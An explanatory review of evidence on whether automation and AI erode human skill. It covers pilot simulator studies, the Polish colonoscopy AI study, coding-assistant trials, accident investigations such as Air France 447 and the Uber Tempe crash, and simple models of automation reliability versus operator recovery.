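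To test hand control, the researchers gave each pilot nine targets for course, speed and altitude during the descent towards the airport, 144 in all. Pilots missed a target if they strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or went well off course. They missed 5 of the 144 targets with full automation and 13 with neither autopilot nor flight director. The difference between the conditions wasn't statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was largely intact, if a little rusty. With only 16 pilots, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate loss. Pilots had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

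The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the whole route and moves on to each new leg automatically. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in their initial training. They had to notice when they passed a beacon, look up the next step on a paper chart, set the equipment for it, and change course or altitude.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of the sequence of steps. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it. Four failed to set the final course to the runway, and the same four flew two miles or more to one side of the point where they should have broken off the landing. Three went below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six took the wrong heading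 afterwards. In all, the pilots made errors in 27 of 160 navigation steps, and only one pilot made none.

Those 27 errors can't be compared directly with the 13 missed targets, because the researchers had to choose what counted as an error in each test. The size of the errors is more informative. When pilots missed an altitude, they were off by an average of about 730 feet while flying by hand on the descent and about 4,700 feet while navigating.

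In the third test, the researchers gave pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the automatic warnings. When the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the researchers blocked the sensors for every airspeed display, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots had two or fewer stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the others had four to 13.

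One possible reason the thinking suffered more than the hand control is that pilots lack feedback when they miss a step. A pilot who forgets a descent sees nothing unusual, because the aircraft flies normally at the wrong height. Another is that navigating without the computer requires pilots to keep an up-to-date picture of the flight in mind, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". The greater decline in thinking fits the retention experiments, in which cognitive skills usually faded more.

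The pilots had also practised one skill more than the other. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none ever navigated by beacons alone. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because only two sometimes flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group still controlled the aircraft fairly well in that condition.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does. To find out whether pilots did this, the researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 percent when it wasn't. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). The study had 16 pilots, so the first correlation could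 plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It also doesn't establish that years of inattention wore the skill away, because a pilot whose mind wandered on the day of the test would probably make more errors whatever their skill.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, and pilots who navigated by beacons every day also made mistakes. The experiment therefore shows which tasks were difficult, but not how much any pilot's skill had declined.

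### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The three main studies of pilots are all at least ten years old. The best-known recent measurement comes from medicine, where researchers could compare the same professionals before and after automation was introduced.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are better protected against cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

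*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to allow staff to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

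| | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089). If the endoscopists' own performance caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that they would have found before but now missed. They found no fewer advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, but these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

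The trial randomised the days on which AI was on, but not the before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. The researchers also had no centres without AI to compare over the same months.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 percent lower than in the first period. But they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

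The workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even without the first 100 at each centre. People who had been waiting may have differed from earlier patients, and endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers couldn't check whether they hurried because they had no record of how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching.

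The researchers respond to the possibility of other changes over time by saying that they kept the study period short and that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to believe that the endoscopists lost an established skill in the same period.

After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it. They did 648 of these, only 18 percent fewer than in the earlier period, so lack of practice can't easily explain why the detection rate fell by a fifth. If AI caused the fall, the endoscopists more likely changed how they searched, perhaps by paying less attention once they were used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on such systems become less motivated and focused when they have to decide alone. Such a change might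 reverse as quickly as it appeared.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues note that high rates at some centres may have fallen partly through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression to the mean should also have raised some low rates, and the rate fell at all four centres.

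The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. That gain would have taken these endoscopists from their original 28.4 percent to 36.5 percent, but they reached only 25.3 percent with AI on. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI lowers detection in the comparison group of such trials, making the benefit of AI look larger than it is. A simpler possibility is that the patients seen after AI arrived had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI.

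### The letters and a contrary result

In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may be reallocating their skill instead of simply losing it. When a tool reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They write that the Polish results show this is already happening. But the study didn't measure where the endoscopists directed their attention, so its results are at least as consistent with the endoscopists simply being less attentive.

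In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point to an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was on. They think users may be looking for the system's marks instead of growths. The experiment measured eye movements only during assistance, so it doesn't show whether the narrower search continues when the AI is off. The letter writers also point out that the study excluded sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori agree that the fall might have been larger if they had counted these lesions.

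The reply is more cautious than much of the discussion of the study. It describes the work as designed to generate hypotheses and says rigorous trials are needed to find out whether the effect is real. In June 2026, Mori repeated that more studies were needed, according to Lenharo's Nature news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026).

By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's findings as a reassuring signal. Endoscopists could plausibly learn from a system that keeps showing them growths they had overlooked. Because the findings conflict, hospitals have reason to measure detection without AI rather than assume that it will fall by six points.

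### Accountants who lost their software

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, and his colleagues. They studied a group of accountants who had continuously used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the accountants no longer had the system, the researchers found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

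A decade is much longer than the few months in Poland, and lack of effort is a poor explanation for forgetting how to do something. But this is a single case, with no comparison group of accountants who kept doing the work by hand. The work may also have changed over the ten years, so some of what the accountants couldn't do may have been new to them. The case shows that a company can lose working knowledge without noticing until it needs it, but not how common this is or how quickly the accountants relearned.

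### Engineers who never learned the code

Software engineers have handed over routine work much faster. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reported this figure itself, and it sells Claude. The figure also measures lines of code, and engineers may still do much of the work of deciding what to build and checking the result.

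Shen and Tamkin (2026), two Anthropic researchers, ran a randomised trial of what software engineers learn while working with an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that 52 engineers did a basic coding task, which Gan and Gan describe as learning a programming library (a set of ready-made functions). All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

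The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did especially badly on questions that asked them to find errors in code. Both groups had the same task, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group were weaker engineers. They may well have put less thought into the task, but that would be one of the ways the assistant reduced learning. Gan and Gan add that results varied with how engineers used the assistant, so the average doesn't apply to every way of working with one.

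The trial measured learning, so it is evidence about people failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. Participants took the quiz straight after one task, so their results don't show whether the gap would persist through months of ordinary work. The trial had not yet been peer reviewed when Lenharo reported it.

Automation can also teach people. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the newer and less skilled ones gained most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of their gains.

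Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they adapted a suggestion, saw how the customer reacted and then handled the next case. He contrasts this with an experiment on nearly 1,000 school students practising mathematics. Students with an unrestricted chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than a control group without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Students with an AI tutor that guided them instead of giving answers did about as well in the exam as the control group. The kind of help seems to matter, although none of these studies isolated the reason.

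### How well each study isolates lost skill

The table ranks the evidence that an existing skill weakened, with the study that best excludes other explanations first.

| Evidence | Selection of people | Differences in the task | Lower effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flying the Needles* | Random choice of pilots, but not random assignment to fleets | Small, apart from any difference in aircraft | Unlikely in a formal test |
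| Ebbatson | Volunteers, who partly chose how often to fly by hand | None: same approach and simulator | Unlikely in a formal test |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers and no comparison group | None between pilots, but different error measures for each skill | Possible, since minds wandered |
| Rinta-Kahila's accountants | One group and no comparison | Work may have changed over a decade | Unlikely to explain forgotten tasks |
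| Budzyń and colleagues | Same 19 endoscopists before and after | Different patients and a changed workload | Plausible |

Shen and Tamkin's trial would rank first for its design, but the table excludes it because its participants had no established skill in the task to lose. The colonoscopy study ranks last because its design can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients, a criticism Gan and Gan also make. It did measure an outcome that matters to patients, and it is the only study in the table that measured the same people before and after automation.

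The order of the middle rows is debatable. Ebbatson's experiment is better evidence that practice matters, because its pilots varied in how much they had, but Casner's is more useful for identifying which skills to worry about. The best-supported finding is therefore that pilots who rarely land an aircraft by hand do it less accurately, which is fairly narrow. The finding that pilots lose the ability to keep track of a flight and diagnose a fault would matter most in an unforeseen emergency, but it depends heavily on 16 pilots whom nobody had tested earlier in their careers.

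## What has happened when people had to take over in an emergency?

A simulator can't fully reproduce a real emergency, in which nobody expects the failure and a mistake can kill people. Accident investigators have reconstructed several such emergencies, sometimes second by second. In three of the four cases here, people took over badly or too late. In the other, an attack on Ukraine's power grid, staff restored the supply by hand.

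### Air France 447: a failure that lasted about a minute

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, controlled by its autopilot and automatic thrust. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

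Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure an aircraft's airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls also changed from a mode called normal law to a version of alternate law, in which the computers no longer stopped the pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft.

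The aircraft was still inside its flight envelope, though close to the upper edge. A simulation showed that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude. Instead, he moved his stick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and also pulled it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

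A stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

Both pilots had realised within seconds that something was wrong with the speed readings. Airbus had a procedure for this that began with turning off the remaining automatic functions and setting a fixed pitch and thrust from memory. Neither pilot called for it. The cockpit's central display listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but no message identified the failed speed readings. The display also showed a maximum speed, which may have made the pilots afraid of flying too fast. The flight director disappeared and returned, at times indicating that the pilot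 should raise the nose.

Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped, because the measured speed had fallen below 60 knots and the computers were designed to reject readings of the wing's angle to the airflow at such low speeds. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The captain had returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, so he heard this confusing pattern but had missed the events that led to it.

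The BEA attributed the accident partly to the poor display of the speed failure and a breakdown in cooperation between the pilots. It also found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Both had practised the unreliable-speed procedure in a simulator in the previous six months, but without the mass of messages that appeared on the real flight. They had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, where they knew the warning was coming.

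This is fairly good evidence of one kind of skill erosion, in which people never acquire the skill. Autopilots fly the aircraft at cruising altitude, so these pilots had no ordinary way to learn how little they should move the stick there. The evidence that their skills decayed is weaker, because nobody had measured how well the two men flew by hand earlier in their careers. In the previous 30 days, one had made one landing and the other had made two. The second man had flown the outward leg to meet a recency requirement, but a landing gives no practice in controlling an aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet. The BEA also cites an internal Air France review, which found that the flying abilities of long-haul pilots and of those trained from scratch were "sometimes poor".

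An out-of-the-loop problem before the failure is a less convincing explanation, because the co-pilots had been discussing the temperature and turbulence, had warned the cabin crew of rough air, and had changed course two minutes earlier. They lost track of the situation after they took over.

The BEA also studied 13 other cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 had lost reliable speed readings in the cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed inside their flight envelopes, and none made a sustained climb like the Air France aircraft's. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. But the BEA found no sign in the records that any of these crews had carried out the procedure either, and crews in similar events often thought the stall warning was false.

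Other pilots have also first reacted with violent control inputs. When a Brazilian A330 lost its speed readings in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up, one as far as the stick would go. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

Before 2009, the airline, Airbus and the authorities were somewhat reassured by the earlier events, because no aircraft had strayed far from its path. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if one such failure in ten led to a crash, 13 in a row would end safely about one time in four.

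### Asiana 214: a crew that thought the speed was under control

Unlike the Air France pilots, who had faulty speed readings for about a minute, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 knew of no fault. They took over late because they didn't realise they needed to. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 hit a seawall at San Francisco airport while trying to land. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

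The crew was making a visual approach, in which pilots judge their path mainly by looking at the runway. Earlier in the descent, the aircraft had unexpectedly begun to climb. The pilot flying corrected this by pulling the throttles back to idle, as GBH's *NTSB* (2014) recounts. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, then switched to a mode called HOLD, which leaves the throttles where the pilot put them.

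The crew nearly reversed this by accident. With the autopilot off, turning off both pilots' flight directors at the same time would have made the autothrottle control the speed again. Some pilots turned both off as an informal habit on another type of approach, although the aircraft's manuals didn't mention it. The pilot flying called for "flight director off", but according to the NTSB's presentation of its findings, the two were never off at the same time.

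The aircraft passed through the correct descent path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the throttles still at idle. The approach no longer met the airline's criteria for continuing, but the crew went on. The monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, and added thrust to abandon the landing. Descending from 500 feet to 90 at a steady 1,200 feet a minute takes about 20 seconds, so either pilot had time to look at the airspeed.

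The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Asiana 214 crash was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and delayed abandoning the landing. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) quotes the investigators, who thought this had made a "mode error" more likely, in which a pilot acts as if the automation were in a different mode.

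Asiana and the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, drew different lessons from the crash. Hart said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it, and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to do so.

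Hart's description covers two problems that need different remedies. A pilot who doesn't know about HOLD needs better training or a clearer display. A pilot who knows about the mode but has stopped checking the airspeed, because the autothrottle has always kept it steady, is complacent. The crew's belief and poor monitoring fit both explanations and probably reinforced each other.

A similar accident near Amsterdam in February 2009 supports the view that the design contributed. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a Boeing 737 whose captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew about the fault but didn't realise that the faulty readings were also going to the autothrottle. The autothrottle reduced engine power too far, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit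 showed the same message for this behaviour as for the one the crew expected. In both accidents, which involved different airlines, the crew lost speed on approach while relying on an autothrottle that wasn't doing what they expected.

Eroded flying skill is harder to find in the Asiana case. Raising the thrust is simple once a pilot knows the speed is falling. But a pilot who regularly controls the throttles by hand gets into the habit of checking the airspeed, and automation removes the need for that habit. The NTSB recommended that Asiana reinforce its procedures for changing the automation's settings and announcing the changes. It also wanted the airline to allow more manual flying, so it evidently thought practice mattered as well.

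### Tempe: an operator who wasn't watching the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Behind the wheel was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video from a camera facing the operator.

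| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
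| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Starts to steer |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't provided for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made it wait a second before any emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent a collision altogether. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between the radars.

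The departure was hidden until the last 1.2 seconds. An alert then was far too late for anyone to respond, so the designers were relying on the operator to notice the departure unprompted. The NTSB calculated that she could have stopped the car in time if she had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. It seems to have subtracted the time the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a car covers less ground each second as it brakes, and this one needed only about 70 feet to stop from that speed. On the NTSB's figures for speed, distance and grip, she could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking.

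The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience and her knowledge of the automation as factors. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of skill erosion, since any ordinary driver can brake for a pedestrian and nothing suggests that she had lost that skill.

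The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. They listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did, so they missed the phone use it would have shown.

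In *Death By Uber 4*, a later commentary, Green objects to the emphasis on the operator. He agrees with the investigators that repetition erodes vigilance, and notes that the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident. He therefore finds it inexplicable that they named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also criticises the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind.

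Green is right about the conditions of the job, but they explain only part of what happened. Attention predictably drifts after dozens of uneventful laps, but the operator chose to play a show on her phone, which broke Uber's rules. Automation made that choice possible, because she could look down for 26 seconds and nothing happened. Companies that rely on people in this position need to check that they are watching, and Uber began doing so in real time after the crash.

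### Ukraine: switching the power back on by hand

In the Ukrainian case, staff knew very quickly that something was wrong, and their main problem was that they could no longer use their controls. On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen passwords to remotely operate the control systems of three regional electricity distribution companies. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT, a US government team that specialised in industrial control system security, interviewed the companies' staff and published an account in February 2016.

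The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers in the control rooms and corrupted the devices that carried commands to some of the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers again from their desks. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Two months later, according to ICS-CERT, all three companies were still running with restrictions.

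The attack took away remote control, but the companies could work without it because they had kept breakers that could be operated on site and enough people within reach who knew how to operate them safely. Crews do similar switching when they isolate equipment for routine maintenance, so this skill probably hadn't had much chance to fade. Nor had automation caused people to forget how to keep the grid in balance.

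The number of people matters as much as their skill. Suppose attackers open the breakers at 30 substations, and a crew needs 40 minutes to reach and restore each one. Ten crews would finish in two hours, but three would need 6 hours and 40 minutes. A company that installs remote control can save money by employing fewer crews, but it may not notice how much slower manual restoration has become until the remote control fails.

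The case supports the claim that manual switching made a fast recovery possible after this attack. Commentators often cite the attack as evidence that older, less automated grids recover better, but it doesn't support that broader claim. ICS-CERT relied mainly on interviews and didn't test how well the crews worked. All three companies had manual switching, so they couldn't be compared with one that lacked it. The attackers had also left the power lines and transformers intact, so the crews mostly had to reconnect a working network. Restarting a grid that has collapsed completely is much harder, because staff must match generation to demand as they reconnect each part.

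In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off all electrical power at several reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant, and the operators lost their instruments and the controls for cooling. As Feary and Roth describe, the written procedures didn't apply, so operators had to work out the state of the plant from their own knowledge. They connected car batteries to sensors to get readings. They improvised skillfully but didn't prevent a major accident. Operators' knowledge is most useful when designers leave them equipment they can apply it to.

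### Why accident reports are weak evidence of lost skill

Investigators know the outcome of an emergency, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was. The same decision can look like good judgement if no crash follows. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew received conflicting instructions from an automatic collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller. The crew followed the controller, which in hindsight was a fatal mistake. Yet Feary and Roth cite research published ten years later in which crews still sometimes followed the controller instead of the system, and in some cases were right to do so.

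The BEA's human factors group tried to reduce this bias by asking whether a different crew would probably have reacted in the same way. Its comparison with other flights partly answers that question, which is more than most accident reports do. For Tempe, the NTSB asked what an attentive driver could have done. Its analysis shows that the crash was avoidable, but not how many operators would still be attentive after so many laps.

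An accident usually has several causes that were all necessary, so nobody can say what share of it was due to lost skill. Air France 447 might have been saved by a clear message about the failed airspeed, a stall warning that kept sounding, or practice at high altitude. If each of these would have prevented the crash on its own, the crash can be attributed entirely to the lack of any one of them. The same difficulty arose at Texas City, where operators made mistakes while their instruments gave misleading readings. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's figures on 75 fatal jet accidents between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure. They conclude that accidents increasingly come from combinations of circumstances that designers hadn't anticipated.

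The format of a report also affects which cause people remember. The BEA set out a succession of events and then listed factors that could explain them. The NTSB states a probable cause, followed by contributing factors. In Tempe, the operator became associated with the probable cause and Uber with the contributing factors, although the investigators blamed the company's safety culture for the conditions in which she worked.

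Investigators also lack any earlier test of the pilots' skills to compare against, as Casner did with his 16 pilots. They can look up licences, flying hours and recent landings, but these record experience rather than ability. All three Air France pilots were properly qualified. A pilot who flies badly in an emergency may have lost a skill, never had it, or been too startled to use it, and a flight recorder captures the same stick movements in each case.

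Accident files also leave out the people who took over successfully. Suppose pilots with little recent manual practice were at the controls in eight out of ten accidents that followed an autopilot failure. If these pilots handled 80 percent of all autopilot failures, their accident rate per failure was the same as other pilots'. If they handled only half, their rate was four times as high. Working out the rates therefore requires a count of all autopilot failures, including those that crews dealt with safely.

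Successful takeovers are hard to count because they leave poor records. The BEA studied 13 cases of unreliable airspeed and knew of several others, but had too little information to use them. It found that crews often described such incidents imprecisely, so by the time anyone recognised their importance, the cockpit voice recording no longer existed.

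## Does better automation make up for a less practised operator?

Accident files also leave out the emergencies that never happened because the automation kept working. These avoided emergencies are the main reason to think better automation can make up for a less practised operator.

Suppose a plant runs its heated vessel in batches, and an accident happens only if the automation fails during a run and the operator doesn't recover. Then:

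accidents per run = failure rate × share of failures not recovered

Better automation lowers the failure rate, and skill erosion raises the share not recovered. The table compares three invented cases.

| | Automation fails | Operators recover | Accidents per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old automation, practised operators | 1 run in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| Much better automation, less practised operators | 1 run in 10,000 | 40% | 0.6 |
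| Slightly better automation, less practised operators | 1 run in 2,000 | 40% | 3 |

The less practised operators fail to recover from 60 percent of the automation's failures, six times the previous 10 percent. The plant is therefore safer than it was only if the automation fails less than a sixth as often, or less than once in 6,000 runs. If it failed half as often, there would still be three times as many accidents as before.

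The case for automation is strong because the damage from lost skill is limited. Operators who could recover from no failures would let through ten times as many as practised operators do. Automation that fails less than a tenth as often is therefore safer even if nobody can take over from it, and there is no similar limit on how far engineers can reduce failures. Automation may also prevent mistakes that people make in routine running, which the formula leaves out. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which crash less often than human drivers do and request guidance from a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous.

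The ceiling depends on how good the operators were. If they used to recover 99 percent of failures rather than 90 percent, and now recover 40 percent, accidents per failure rise by a factor of 60 rather than six. The automation must then fail 60 times less often to make up for the lost skill. A company that has never measured its operators' recovery rate doesn't know which of these improvements it needs.

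A company may also lose some of the safety gain by running the plant more often. If the plant with much better automation doubles its number of runs, it will have 1.2 accidents in the time it used to have one, although each run is safer. Running closer to the limits would also use up the gain, and Rasmussen expected people to use up any wider margin this way.

### The failures that are left

In the example so far, all failures were equally hard to recover from. In practice, engineers are most likely to fix the failures that happen often and that they understand, so the ones that remain may be the most unusual and the hardest to recover from.

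Suppose the old automation fails ten times in 10,000 runs. Nine of these failures are easy, and practised operators recover from 95 percent of them. The other one is hard, and they recover from it 45 percent of the time. This gives the original overall recovery rate of 90 percent and one accident in 10,000 runs. If engineers then eliminate all the easy failures, the automation fails a tenth as often, but accidents fall only from 1 to 0.55 in 10,000 runs, because the easy failures caused less than half of them.

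The recovery rate has also halved, from 90 to 45 percent, although no operator has lost any skill. A manager who saw only those two figures might blame the operators. If their skill then fades and they recover only 20 percent of the hard failures, the plant will have 0.8 accidents in 10,000 runs. If they recover none, it will have one accident, as it did at the start.

Rare failures also give operators little experience of real takeovers. An operator who oversees 500 runs a year would see a failure every two years with the old automation and every 20 years with the new. Most operators would then see only one or two failures in their careers, too few for them or their managers to know how well they handle a takeover.

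### Why a company may choose to let skill go

Companies partly determine their operators' recovery rate by deciding how much practice to pay for. Gan and Gan model that choice for an organisation whose staff look for a particular kind of error, such as a fault in a software update. An automated checker helps the staff but is sometimes unavailable.

In the model, three kinds of evidence help people detect an error. Anyone can use the basic evidence, trained staff add their skill, and the checker adds its own information while it works. The three strengths add up. If staff wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

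Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

where *K* is the staff's skill, *G* is the strength of the checker and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. *G* is zero when the checker is down.

Extra evidence helps less when there is already a lot of it. Training that raises staff skill from 0.48 to 1.48 increases detection from 53 to 64 percent beside a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), but only from 99.3 to 99.5 percent beside a strong one (*G* = 16). With no checker, the same training increases detection from 21 to 37 percent. A better checker therefore reduces the benefit of skill while it is working, but skill remains just as useful when the checker is down.

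Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill an organisation would keep if it minimised its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. The table shows the results for three checkers after a long period without an interruption.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker working | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
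| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, staff are hardly better prepared for an interruption than people with no specialist training, who would detect 12.6 percent of errors. The organisation starts rebuilding their skill immediately and mostly closes the gap within ten periods, but this is too late to help with the errors that arrive first.

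An organisation that bears all the harm would still accept this because it has to pay for skill all the time, and most of that skill fades before anyone needs it. In the model, the checker works for about 33 periods between interruptions, while skill without practice halves in just over four periods. Practice is also expensive because people do work that the automation would have done faster. The organisation therefore gives up practice on routine work first and keeps a little cheap training.

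This policy makes sense on average, because better automation more than makes up for the lost skill. Over a long history of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation that can correct a missed error later should care about the average, while one that could lose a plant during an interruption should care more about how many errors it misses then.

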